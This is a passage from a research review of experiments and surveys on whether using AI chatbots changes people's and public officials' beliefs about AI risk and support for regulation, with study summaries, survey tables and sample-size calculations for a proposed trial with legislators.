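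The experiments also gave people different experiences of AI. People who use ChatGPT to rewrite an awkward email, hoping to win a bonus, learn that it is useful to them, and the vast majority of the UK users rated it useful or very useful. A short chat may only show people that the bot is pleasant. If liking a tool is what reduces the sense of threat, half an hour of useful work should reduce it more than a few minutes of conversation.

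The wording of the questions probably matters too. People can answer a question about "a serious threat to humanity" from their general feeling about AI, and using ChatGPT had just improved that feeling among participants. Schmidt and colleagues asked about AI in separate areas, including medicine, recruitment and governance, which gives people more reason to think about each one. An official who likes her chatbot might therefore become less likely to tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity, but give the same estimate as before if asked how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

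The trials' dates may explain a little of the difference. Haslberger and colleagues describe the public discussion of AI around the time of their study as alarmist, so people may have had more fear in July for a good experience to reduce. Prior experience with chatbots is a less convincing explanation. Beginners have the most to learn from a first conversation, so one would expect the April trial to have the larger effect, but it did not.

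In both trials, people came away more aware of what AI could not do, which limits how far the results apply to officials in 2026. Someone who worked with a chatbot for half an hour in 2023 might reasonably have concluded that it was handy but no threat to humanity, while someone who watches a current agent do a day's work in half an hour could conclude otherwise. The researchers also tie their results to the period. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports their warning that people may become more worried about their own jobs as AI gets more powerful and companies use it more.

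### Working for an algorithm

The most carefully disguised of the three trials was a field experiment published in the *British Journal of Political Science* and summarized in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*. In February 2023, the researchers hired American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. The workers first took a survey that asked, among many unrelated questions, whether computer algorithms should replace human officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols, who gets parole and how to allocate food stamps.

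The workers then applied for one of two follow-up jobs, a dull one for $1 and a more prestigious one for $3. The researchers assigned everyone at random, but when the workers learned three days later which job they had got, some were told that an algorithm had assessed them and others that a named member of the team had. Both jobs were in fact the same task, reading eight comments by experts and rating how positive or negative they were. Some workers rated comments that were mostly favorable to AI, some rated mostly unfavorable ones, and others rated comments about fashion.

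Four to seven days after the task, what looked like a different employer invited the workers to a seemingly unrelated survey, which repeated the questions about algorithms in government. This separation is an advantage over the UK trial. Workers had little reason to connect the survey with the task, so they were unlikely to choose answers to please anyone, and any effect had to last several days to be detected. In total, 1,502 people completed the final survey.

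Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to workers' views on policy, even among those it had turned down for the better job. The largest estimate was 0.010 on the researchers' standardized scale, with an interval reaching about 0.025. By contrast, reading eight short favorable comments about AI raised support for its use in government by 0.043 to 0.045. The effect of having an algorithmic boss was therefore at most a little over half as large.

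The workers certainly noticed what kind of boss they had. Those managed by an algorithm were less satisfied with the assignment, put less effort into the task and may have made more mistakes. Many complained that an algorithm could not know what they were capable of. But they did not apply these complaints to the question of whether algorithms should decide who gets food stamps, which fits the idea that people keep personal experience separate from politics.

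The comments changed the views even of workers who had initially disagreed with them. For enforcing building rules, favorable comments raised support for using AI by 12 points and unfavorable ones lowered it by 8. The comments had little effect on views about parole and other punishments, where workers were most opposed to AI from the start. A briefing on AI risk might change officials' views in the same way, but these comments were about accuracy, fairness and discrimination, not catastrophe.

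Being managed by an algorithm differs from using a chatbot. The workers received a decision and had only the researchers' word that an algorithm had made it. They did not give the algorithm instructions, get help from it or see it improve, whereas an official with a chatbot directs the tool and chooses what to do with the answer. The final survey also measured support for the government's own use of algorithms, which is neither a belief about advanced-AI risk nor support for regulating AI companies. The trial is good evidence that people can have a vivid experience with AI and still not apply it to policy, but much weaker evidence on whether everyday use makes people less worried about AI.

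### Longer use and newer models

People in these trials had at most one short session with AI, whereas everyday use lasts for months. Later trials lasted longer, but most are small or compare the wrong groups.

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) tested repeated use. In the spring of 2025, 52 students in Singapore chatted with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes each evening for five days, and kept a journal for another five days. The order was random. After chatting, they saw the technology as more empathetic and more lifelike than after journaling, but their general attitudes to AI were no different.

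This is weak evidence of no effect. With 52 people, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more, which is larger than the effect in the UK trial. The design could also hide a lasting effect. About half of the students chatted first. If chatting made them permanently more favorable to AI, they would have been just as favorable after their week of journaling, and comparing the two weeks would show no difference. A baseline measurement would have helped, but the researchers didn't take one.

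Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the large trial that comes closest to everyday use, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an AI assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in summer 2026 they paid American voters to use it for about 12 weeks. In the first four weeks, participants used it to plan trips, check political claims and look up economic data. Their average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and ended higher than their trust in AI in general.

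That fits with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that people warm to the tool they use more than to AI as a whole. However, Velez and colleagues were studying something else and gave every participant the assistant, so we can't tell how much their trust would have changed without it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of the assistant, one of which quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. They also asked seven questions about attitudes to AI at the end, but used them only to compare the versions. If they had left a random group without any assistant, those questions would have been the best available evidence on whether regular use changes general attitudes to AI.

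The trial helps ease a related worry that chatbots might influence officials through what they say about AI, on purpose or not. Eight weeks of quiet argument from a chatbot changed opinions on basic income by only 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for one openly persuasive conversation. One reason is that the topic seldom came up, and 40% of the people assigned to the arguing version never encountered it. AI catastrophe has fewer obvious links to everyday conversations than basic income, which relates to jobs and money, so an official who uses a chatbot to draft letters will probably read very little from it about loss of control unless she asks.

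Velez and colleagues also found that such effects fade. In a pilot, they instructed the assistant to defend social media whenever users raised it, and paid people to raise it. This changed attitudes by 0.17 SD that week. The effect fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later, and by the ninth week it was 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero. If the effect in the UK trial faded at a similar rate, little of the effect of a half-hour session would remain after two months. But everyday use repeats the experience, so its effect might last or even grow.

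Smaller studies suggest that use changes specific concerns more than overall ones. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) compared students who had an AI assistant for coursework with a control group. Those with the assistant became less concerned about inaccurate answers. Concern about relying on AI too much rose more among students who engaged little with the work than among those who questioned the assistant's answers. A single overall rating of risk might have missed both changes.

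*Safety Nudges* (2026) showed people warnings about risks while they used a chatbot. Participants judged individual answers less likely to be correct, but their overall trust in chatbots barely fell. Afterwards, 27 of the 45 participants said they were more cautious about chatbot answers, or trusted them less, even without the warnings.

Seeing what AI can do may have a different effect from using it. In *Between AI fear and digital agency*, a survey experiment with 1,800 people, exposure to political content made by AI increased participants' sense of risk, especially among those who knew less about AI. Participants in that experiment were shown AI content, while the UK participants controlled the AI and benefited from it. Many officials are in both positions, since they draft letters with a chatbot and also worry about fake videos of themselves.

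Betai and Chen (2025) registered a trial, *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, with 3,500 to 4,000 people, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. One group receives a tutorial on using AI, and the outcomes include support for regulation. The registry entry gives no results, and reading a tutorial is different from using AI. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to use AI agents, or given them any AI tool for weeks while others went without, and then asked them about the risks of advanced AI.

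### How large a trial with officials would have to be

Someone could run such a trial with officials, but not with members of Congress alone. Suppose that half of the officials without AI agree that advanced AI poses a serious threat, and that researchers want to detect a change of 8 points, slightly less than in the UK trial. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, and want an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The standard formula gives:

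people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.08² ≈ 613

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split, and 0.08 is the 8-point change the researchers are looking for. The two groups together need about 1,226 people, but Congress has 535 voting members. If all of them took part, the trial could reliably detect only a change of at least about 12 points. If a quarter did, which would still be impressive, the minimum would be about 24 points.

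The number of people needed depends heavily on the assumed effect. The UK trial's results are compatible with an effect of anywhere from 4 to 16 points. If the true effect is 4 points, the researchers would need four times as many people, or about 2,450 per group.

A trial needs far fewer participants if researchers also measure people's beliefs at the start. Most of the variation in people's answers comes from differences that existed before anyone used a chatbot, and adjusting for their earlier answers to the same questions removes much of it. This multiplies the required number of participants by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between people's earlier and later answers.

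| Correlation between earlier and later answers | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline measurement | 613 | 1,226 |
| 0.5 | 460 | 920 |
| 0.7 | 313 | 626 |
| 0.8 | 221 | 442 |
| 0.9 | 117 | 234 |

A single yes-or-no question rarely gives a correlation as high as those near the bottom of the table, because people whose opinions are near the middle often change their answer for no particular reason. Asking several questions more than once gives a higher correlation. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measurements of each person's opinion and a few other characteristics. This cut their standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is, to roughly half that of a simple comparison of the same people. Quadrupling the sample would have had about the same effect.

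The required sample grows again because some officials in the AI group won't use the tool, and some in the comparison group will use one anyway, perhaps on their own phones. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second use AI, usage differs by only 60 percentage points. An 8-point effect of use then appears as a gap of 4.8 points, and the researchers need about 2.8 times as many people. Even with a correlation of 0.8, that raises the requirement from 221 per group back to 613. Dropout raises it further. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, 19% did not answer the final survey.

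State legislators and legislative staff are the realistic participants. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, so a trial with a decent baseline would have enough people if one in ten agreed to take part and nearly all of them stuck to their assigned group. Congressional offices employ many thousands of aides, who do much of the drafting and research that officials use AI for. Recruiting either group by email alone would probably fail. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters and ended up with 3,160 participants, fewer than one in 1,500. Researchers would need a legislature's administrators to run the trial with them.

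Administrators might agree to a lottery because a legislature that buys a new AI tool often can't give it to everyone at once, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who goes first. The people still waiting would form the comparison group. It is difficult to find officials who have never used a chatbot, but the lottery could be for something newer, such as an agent. Senate offices do not yet have access to the most advanced tools, so a random half of the interested offices could receive them a few months before the rest.

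The lottery should choose whole offices, because aides who sit together share tips and opinions. This makes the results less precise, so the trial needs more people. With ten aides per office and a modest similarity between colleagues (a correlation of 0.05), the total rises by 45%, from 442 aides to about 641, or 65 offices, again assuming that nearly everyone sticks to the assignment. The researchers could disguise the study's purpose, as the Mechanical Turk experiment did, and ask about AI risk in a separate survey weeks later, among questions on other subjects. They should also ask how likely the officials think a specific catastrophe is.

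## Surveys comparing users and non-users among the public

The people in those trials used AI for at most a few months. Surveys of the public include the many people who have now used it for years, but they can rarely show whether use caused their views. In the United States and Britain, frequent users view AI much more favorably overall than other people do. In the US, they are also slightly less likely to want more regulation, but about as likely as anyone else to expect AI to harm privacy and jobs. Very little published evidence shows whether frequent users are more or less likely to expect a catastrophe.

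### The Annenberg panel

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. The center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026 and grouped them by how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Non-users had not used it at all, light users had used it between once and "a few times", and heavy users had used it "many times" or "almost every day".

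| View | Non-users (253 people) | Light users (583) | Heavy users (483) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over 10 years will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI's impact on the US over 10 years will be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done too much to regulate AI | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| AI will be bad for education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
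| AI will be bad for children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be bad for personal privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| AI will be *very* bad for personal privacy | 51% | 46% | 39% |

The 25-point gap in general attitude between non-users and heavy users (first row) is far too big to be chance, even with only 253 non-users, whose percentages have a margin of error of about 8 points. But as many heavy users expect a negative impact as a positive one.

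The 8-point gap in the third row could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 9 points. But when the center asked the same question in February and March, 60% of heavy users said government had done too little, compared with 70% of light users and 67% of non-users, so a small difference is probably real. Still, few heavy users want less regulation than there is now. Only 6% said government had done too much, while 29% thought it had done about the right amount, roughly twice the share among non-users.

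Using AI makes almost no difference to whether people expect it to harm privacy or jobs, but it is associated with how severe they expect the harm to be. Non-users were more likely to say they were unsure. Excluding unsure respondents, 78% of non-users and 73% of heavy users expected harm to privacy. This gap is much smaller than the one in general attitude toward AI.

As in the trials, the wording of the question probably matters. Someone can find a chatbot very useful and still assume the company keeps everything they type. The center asked about 13 areas, but not about catastrophe or loss of human control.

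Two features of the survey limit how far these figures apply to officials who use chatbots. The 483 heavy users probably included few, if any, officials. The survey also let respondents decide what counts as AI when they reported their use, so some may have been thinking of the summaries at the top of search results.

### The same gap in other surveys

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and found a similar pattern. On seven-point scales, using a tool such as ChatGPT was associated with 0.86 points more support for developing AI further, but only 0.26 points less concern about a list of eight specific outcomes. Most of these were everyday harms, such as scam calls, fake election photos and losing one's job. The closest item to advanced-AI risk was robots becoming conscious, though whether an AI system is conscious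 is a separate question from whether it is dangerous.

Palm and colleagues adjusted for sex, education, income, party and religiosity, as well as trust in science and whether people thought Silicon Valley should be free to innovate. The gap remained, so a general liking for technology is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least as far as a few survey questions can measure it.

A more recent British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), asked 2,002 adults in December 2025 to rate whether chatbots and similar tools will do more harm than good (0) or more good than harm (100). People who used these tools at least weekly scored about 19 points higher than the rest, after adjusting for age, sex, education and politics. Their odds of being worried about the risks were 0.35 times those of the rest. Since about 70% of the whole sample was worried, this works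 out to roughly 63% of regular users and 83% of everyone else, so most regular users were worried too.

The British participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and 93% had used a language model before. Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that found the figure was 58% among the British public. The people they counted as less regular users had therefore mostly tried a chatbot and not made a habit of it, rather than never tried one. Graduates and non-graduates had nearly identical attitudes once use was taken into account, which is mildly useful for thinking about officials, most of whom have degrees.

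The widest gap comes from Gallup's *AI*, which reports on a June 2025 survey. Participants chose between two descriptions of AI. The first was that it is just the latest in a long line of technological advances that people will learn to use to improve their lives. The second was that it is very different from earlier technology and "threatens to harm humans and society". Among daily users of generative AI (programs that produce text, images or music), 71% chose the first description, compared with 35% of those who never used it.

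This is closer to a question about severe harm than the others, but it combines how new AI is with how harmful it will be. It has no good answer for someone who thinks AI is unprecedented and will be wonderful, or for someone who thinks it is an ordinary technology that will do a lot of damage. A daily user may choose the first description because chatbots have come to seem ordinary, without having a view on how dangerous a much more capable system would be.

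Gallup also found that people with smart devices, such as robot vacuum cleaners and fitness trackers, were about 20 points more likely than people without them to choose the favorable description. People learn very little about whether AI threatens society from owning a robot vacuum, so most of that gap is probably due to selection. If so, selection probably also explains a good part of the 36-point gap for generative AI.

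Using AI probably explains some of the gap between users and non-users, because in the 2023 UK experiment half an hour with ChatGPT improved general attitudes among people chosen at random. But those effects were around 10 points or less, and the gaps in these surveys are two or three times as large. Worry may also keep people from using AI. *Women Worry, Men Adopt* (2026) examines this possibility in Britain, where women are more worried about AI and less likely to use it. Each survey it draws on sampled different people, so it cannot show whether the worry came first.

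In a survey with the Telescope Foundation, Gallup (2025) counted how many AI-enabled products people had used in the past week. Those who had used five or six were more optimistic than others about AI in medicine but more pessimistic about misinformation, which 75% of them expected AI to make worse. Perhaps people who spend more time with these products see more fake material, or learn how easy it is to make.

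### Are the heaviest users the most worried?

Some commentary in 2026 reported the opposite pattern. In *The people who use AI the most are also the most worried*, Olson points out that 66% of Americans under 30 have used a chatbot and that 48% of them expect AI to harm society, both the highest shares of any age group. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures are 23% and 35%. He concludes that the adults who use chatbots most are also the most convinced that AI will do harm.

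The figures are correct, but they compare age groups rather than users and non-users. The young people who use chatbots may not be the ones who expect harm. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. An invented example with 200 people shows how badly it can mislead.

| | Users | Worried users | Non-users | Worried non-users | Worried overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
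| 100 younger people | 60 | 24 (40%) | 40 | 26 (65%) | 50% |
| 100 older people | 20 | 3 (15%) | 80 | 32 (40%) | 35% |
| All 200 | 80 | 27 (34%) | 120 | 58 (48%) | 43% |

In the example, the younger group uses AI more and worries more, as in Olson's chart, but users worry less than non-users in both age groups and overall. The younger group worries more for a reason other than AI use, such as the job market they are about to enter.

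The Annenberg figures show that this is more than a theoretical possibility, because they divide the same people both ways.

| Age | Heavy users of AI | Expect a negative impact on the US |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 37% | 47% |
| 30–49 | 46% | 42% |
| 50–64 | 29% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 21% | 30% |

Among these respondents, 29% of heavy users expect a negative impact, compared with 54% of non-users. When the results are sorted by age, as in this table, use and worry can appear to go together because both are lowest among the oldest people. The table also shows that people aged 30 to 49 are the heaviest users and are less negative than people under 30. Olson's own figures hint at this difference in use, with 34% of people in their thirties and forties using a chatbot daily, compared with 31% of those under 30.

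Which age group worries most also depends on the question. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that, in a June survey, 59% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the highest share of any age group. Those under 30 were next, at 55%. This result doesn't justify concluding that the people who use AI least are the most worried, any more than a survey in which young people worried most would justify the opposite conclusion.

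Age may hide part of the difference between users and non-users. In the invented example, users are 25 points less worried than non-users of the same age, but only about 15 points less worried overall, because so many users are young. This fits the British data, in which Enock and Margetts found that, among people with the same level of use, each extra decade of age went with slightly lower odds of worry. A comparison that ignores age would therefore make regular users look slightly more worried, relative to non-users, than a comparison of people the same age would.

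Part of Olson's claim could still be true. The Annenberg Public Policy Center does not break down each age group by use, so young heavy users might be an exception to the overall pattern. He is also right more broadly that widespread use among young people has not made them comfortable with AI.

### Why a country can use AI more and like it less

In February 2026, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. The 2024 question was worded differently and went only to people who had heard of chatbots, so the true rise may be somewhat larger or smaller. Americans have not become less worried over this period, although one might expect them to if users are less worried than non-users.

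Gallup's 2025 article suggested that "as usage expands, acceptance may follow." A year later, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that the share who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39%. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reported that in Quinnipiac University polls over the same year, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, while the share using AI for research rose from 37% to more than half.

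Over the longer term, concern has not climbed steadily along with use. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, when only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT, so most of the newly concerned had not tried it. The share has hardly changed since, at 51% in 2024 and 52% in 2026, but between those years concern rose from 39% to 55% among people under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup's 39% is also almost the same as its figure for 2023.

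Users can be less worried about AI than non-users even while the country as a whole grows more worried. Suppose that 40% of users and 55% of non-users are worried. When a third of the country uses chatbots, about 50% of people are worried overall. If use then rises to 49% and nothing else changes, the overall figure falls to about 48%. But if bad news about AI meanwhile raises the share who are worried by 6 points in both groups, the overall figure rises to about 54%, although the gap between users and non-users is still 15 points.

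The spread of chatbots could not have changed the national figure much anyway. Even if the whole 25-point gap in the Annenberg survey were an effect of use, which it almost certainly is not, turning another 16% of the country into users would lower the national figure by only 0.16 × 25 = 4 points. A year of news about layoffs, data centers or misbehaving agents could easily outweigh that. So the national trend would not show whether using AI makes people more or less worried, even if concern had fallen.

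Surveys can also show both users and non-users becoming more worried when nobody has changed their mind, because the makeup of each group changes as more people start using AI. Early adopters tend to be keen on technology, and the people who follow them are usually warier. Suppose the next people to start using chatbots are more worried than existing users but less worried than the remaining non-users. Average worry rises among users because the newcomers are warier than the people they join, and it rises among non-users because the least worried of them have left.

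The same could happen in a legislature. If a parliament gives all its staff a chatbot and a survey two years later finds them more worried about AI, using the chatbot may still have reduced their worry slightly, with events over the same period increasing it by much more. To separate these effects, researchers need to follow the same people over time.

### Following the same people

The best panel so far is a Danish one on health care. Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, asked 5,899 people whether AI's benefits in health care outweighed its risks. They asked in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT launched, and again in 2024, by which time 1,195 of the participants had used it.

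The first survey clearly shows selection. In 2022, 62% of the people who would later use ChatGPT thought the benefits were greater, compared with 35% of those who would not. The gap was about 26 points in both years, so all of it existed before ChatGPT was released.

Even so, Isaksen and colleagues conclude that using ChatGPT made people's views more positive, mainly by helping undecided people make up their minds. Among people who were unsure in 2022, 29% of those who then used ChatGPT had switched to "benefits" by 2024, compared with 14% of the others. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, the odds of switching rather than staying unsure were about three times as high for users. People who already saw mainly benefits were also more likely to keep that view if they used ChatGPT (71% compared with 52%).

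The totals suggest a different conclusion. Between the two surveys, the share who saw mainly benefits fell by 5.8 points in both groups, from 61.5% to 55.7% among users and from 35.1% to 29.3% among non-users. If the two groups would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT, its effect on this answer was about zero, give or take 3 or 4 points. The share who saw mainly risks rose slightly more among users, by 4.5 points compared with 3.1 among non-users.

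Both sets of figures are correct, and statisticians call this kind of conflict Lord's paradox. It arises here partly because people's answers are unstable. Almost half of the non-users who chose "benefits" in 2022 chose something else two years later. People who give an untypical answer tend to return to the answer that people like them usually give. Future ChatGPT users were a favorable group from the start, so those who happened to be unsure in 2022 were likely to move towards "benefits" whether or not they used ChatGPT. The assumption behind the totals may also be wrong, since a group that starts out more favorable has more room to become less so. On balance, the Danish data are compatible with a small improvement or none, and give little support to a large one.

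The study is hard to apply to legislators because its participants were 65 years old on average, only 155 of them used ChatGPT often, and a person can think AI is good at reading scans and still fear how it will develop.

The Annenberg survey could provide more direct evidence because it interviewed the same 1,241 people in both spring and summer, and many of them gave different answers about how often they used AI. However, the published report gives changes in views only for the whole panel, not for the people whose use changed. The panel's expectations about AI's impact barely moved over the four months.

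The changes in its usage groups, though, are consistent with people who had turned against AI giving it up, which would widen the gap even if using AI had not made anyone less worried. The share of Americans who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% in the spring to 21% in the summer, and the share using it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Meanwhile, the share expecting a negative impact rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users. The groups are small enough for these shifts to be chance, but the center could check whether people who turned against AI gave it up by looking at those who moved between groups.

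Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed Americans six times, at two-month intervals, between September 2024 and July 2025. According to their employer, the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, the questions cover how people use AI, how much they trust it, and what risks and opportunities they see in it. The six rounds of data might show which changes first, people's use of AI or their sense of risk, but the researchers have not yet published an answer.

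### Belief in catastrophe among users

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Pollsters seldom publish the answers to such questions separately for people who use AI and people who do not.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports the closest published figure, from a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Participants rated four statements on a seven-point scale. One was "AI is likely to cause human extinction," and the others were about harm to themselves, to people in the US and to future generations. The average of the four ratings had a correlation of −0.11 with how often participants used AI systems or came across news about them.

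With a correlation that small, differences in exposure account for only about 1% of the differences in perceived risk. People one standard deviation higher in exposure scored about 0.2 points lower on perceived risk. Exposure was much more closely related to trust in chatbots, robots and other AI, with a correlation of 0.49. This resembles the Annenberg pattern, in which use was linked far more strongly to liking AI than to dismissing its dangers.

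Exposure was also only weakly related to support for the strictest policies. People with more exposure were less likely to support slowing AI down, but this link disappeared after controlling for their trust in AI, its makers and the government. With other factors held constant, exposure did not significantly predict support for bans, including a ban on developing AI that is smarter than humans.

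The figure combines extinction with milder harms. It also combines AI use with reading the news, although the two may have opposite effects. Most participants had hardly used AI in 2023. But the data are public, so a researcher could test whether AI use alone is related to answers to the extinction question alone.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 American adults about AI systems that have feelings or other experiences of their own. Most (59%) agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without experiences. People who used generative AI more were less likely to agree, and less likely to want governments to ban such systems. This also suggests that users fear AI slightly less, though these questions were about an unusual kind of AI.

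People who know more about AI may be more likely to fear catastrophe. In a late-2024 YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognize its benefits.

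A person can be good at using AI without knowing much about how companies build it, because using a chatbot teaches people mainly about its answers. Li and colleagues gave 960 Americans short scenarios in which an imaginary chatbot went wrong. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with the developer's choices, such as how to collect data. People who claim to know a great deal about AI may know less than they say, and people who are frightened of AI may read more about it.

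A better survey would not be difficult to run. A poll as large as Jain's could reliably detect a gap of 5 or 6 percentage points between users and non-users in the belief that AI is likely to cause extinction, if it included a question on how often people use chatbots and about half of respondents used them.

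## Surveys of officials and their staff

Pollsters have asked officials in Washington, American state capitals and several other countries how much they use AI. Others have asked officials what they think of AI, but the most detailed survey of their beliefs closed in June 2023, before most officials could have been using AI regularly.

### How much officials use AI

The largest survey of federal officials, by the consultancy Penta Group, covered 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Six in ten said they use AI at least once a day, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*. The most common uses were background research on policy (42%), writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%).

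In the same survey, 27% said AI had helped them form their views on an issue, up from 17% the year before. Even if all of these people use AI daily, more than half of the daily users did not say so.

The published account leaves out how Penta found its respondents, when it questioned them, and how many were members of Congress rather than aides or agency staff. Members and aides can differ a lot, even in the same office. Representative Cleo Fields of Louisiana does not use AI, according to The Washington Post, while his press secretary says it saves her three or four hours a week. Congress has only 535 voting members, so most of Penta's respondents must be other people, and "six in ten policymakers" mainly describes staff.

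Other Washington surveys also find that use is common, but they are even harder to interpret. Avoq's *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026) reports that 96% of "policy insiders" use AI. The headline of the firm's announcement describes this as daily use, but the text mentions only personal or professional use, and the insiders may include advocates and others outside government. BriefGlance's *Congressional Aides Prefer Hybrid AI Regulation Over Federal Preemption*, a short summary of a survey called Capitol Pulse, reports that over half of congressional aides use AI regularly, but it doesn't define "regularly". Roughly half of the 6,000 Copilot licenses the House bought are in use, which is a less subjective measure, though aides may prefer other chatbots.

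The best source on state legislators is the Gongwer-Werth Legislative Opinion Poll, a small anonymous poll of the Ohio General Assembly. In March 2026, 40 of the 132 members answered its six questions about AI. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports that most respondents use AI in their legislative work and think it makes them more efficient. Only one respondent (3%) said AI should be avoided, but legislators who dislike AI may have been less inclined to answer.

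*Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by State Legislatures* (Clark, 2024) reports on a 2024 survey of legislative staff in many states by the National Conference of State Legislatures, an association that serves legislators and their staff. Staff from at least 8 states said they were using AI tools, and staff from at least 20 said they were considering it. These figures count states, so a legislature where one staff member uses AI counts the same as one where everyone does.

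Surveys of government employees mostly show lower use than in Washington, but they vary widely.

| Who ran the survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University and the Hoover Institution | More than 1,000 civil servants in 12 US states | 25% for work, about 17% at least weekly |
| MissionSquare Research Institute, with Morning Consult | 2,000 US state and local employees, January 2025 | 46% for work, 17% daily |
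| Gallup | US public-sector employees, late 2025 | 43% at least a few times a year, 21% daily or several times a week |
| Public First, sponsored by Google | 3,335 public servants in 10 countries | More than 70% |

The Hoover Institution's figures are probably the oldest in the table, since it compares them with private-sector figures from early 2024. Use has grown since then. Smart Cities Dive reports that Gallup's figure rose from 17% in mid-2023 to 43%. The surveys also set different thresholds for counting someone as a user. Gallup includes some people who open a chatbot three times a year, which is not everyday use. In the Public First survey, published by the Center for Data Innovation (2026), only 18% of public servants said they think governments use AI effectively, so public servants can use AI themselves without being impressed by how their employers use it.

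Most public employees do not shape policy. In the MissionSquare survey (Young 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce*), 42% of respondents work in schools and only 6% in management or administration. Respondents in engineering, finance, IT, law and management use AI the most, with 54% using it at least weekly. The Hoover survey similarly found the highest adoption among senior employees. The civil servants who write regulations therefore probably use AI more than the averages suggest.

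### Users' optimism about their own jobs

The Hoover survey comes closest to comparing the attitudes of officials who do and don't use AI. It asked civil servants how AI would affect their work over the next five years. Overall, 41% were optimistic, 24% expected no real change and 16% were negative. Among those already using AI, three in four were optimistic.

The Hoover Institution does not give a figure for non-users, but its other figures imply that about 30% of them are optimistic. If a quarter of respondents use AI and 75% of those users are optimistic, users account for about 19 points of the 41% of all respondents who are optimistic. The remaining 22 points come from the three-quarters who don't use AI. The gap in optimism between users and non-users is therefore roughly 45 points, much wider than the 25-point gap in expectations of harm that the Annenberg Public Policy Center found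 between heavy users and non-users among the public.

Selection probably explains much of this gap. People with advanced degrees, higher incomes and senior positions adopted AI first, and they may have more reason to expect it to help their careers. Experience may also justify some of the gap, since 70% of users said AI had improved the quality of their work.

The survey's questions about risk do not cover catastrophe. Stanford University describes a survey about use, productivity, limitations, investment, training and security. Civil servants' most common concern was inaccurate information, alongside security, data privacy and transparency. Young's respondents chose from a similar list, with data privacy and security (45%) and reliability (37%) ahead of losing their jobs to AI (31%). These are reasonable questions about workplace software, but a respondent who feared a rogue AI could have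 recorded that only under "another concern".

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence on beliefs. It reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, cities and townships. The first included 524 officials in April and May 2022, about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The second included 504 in May and June 2023, about half a year after the release.

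| View | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% | +18 (+12 to +24) |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans only) | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| AI's long-run impact will be negative | 35% | 55% | +20 (+14 to +26) |

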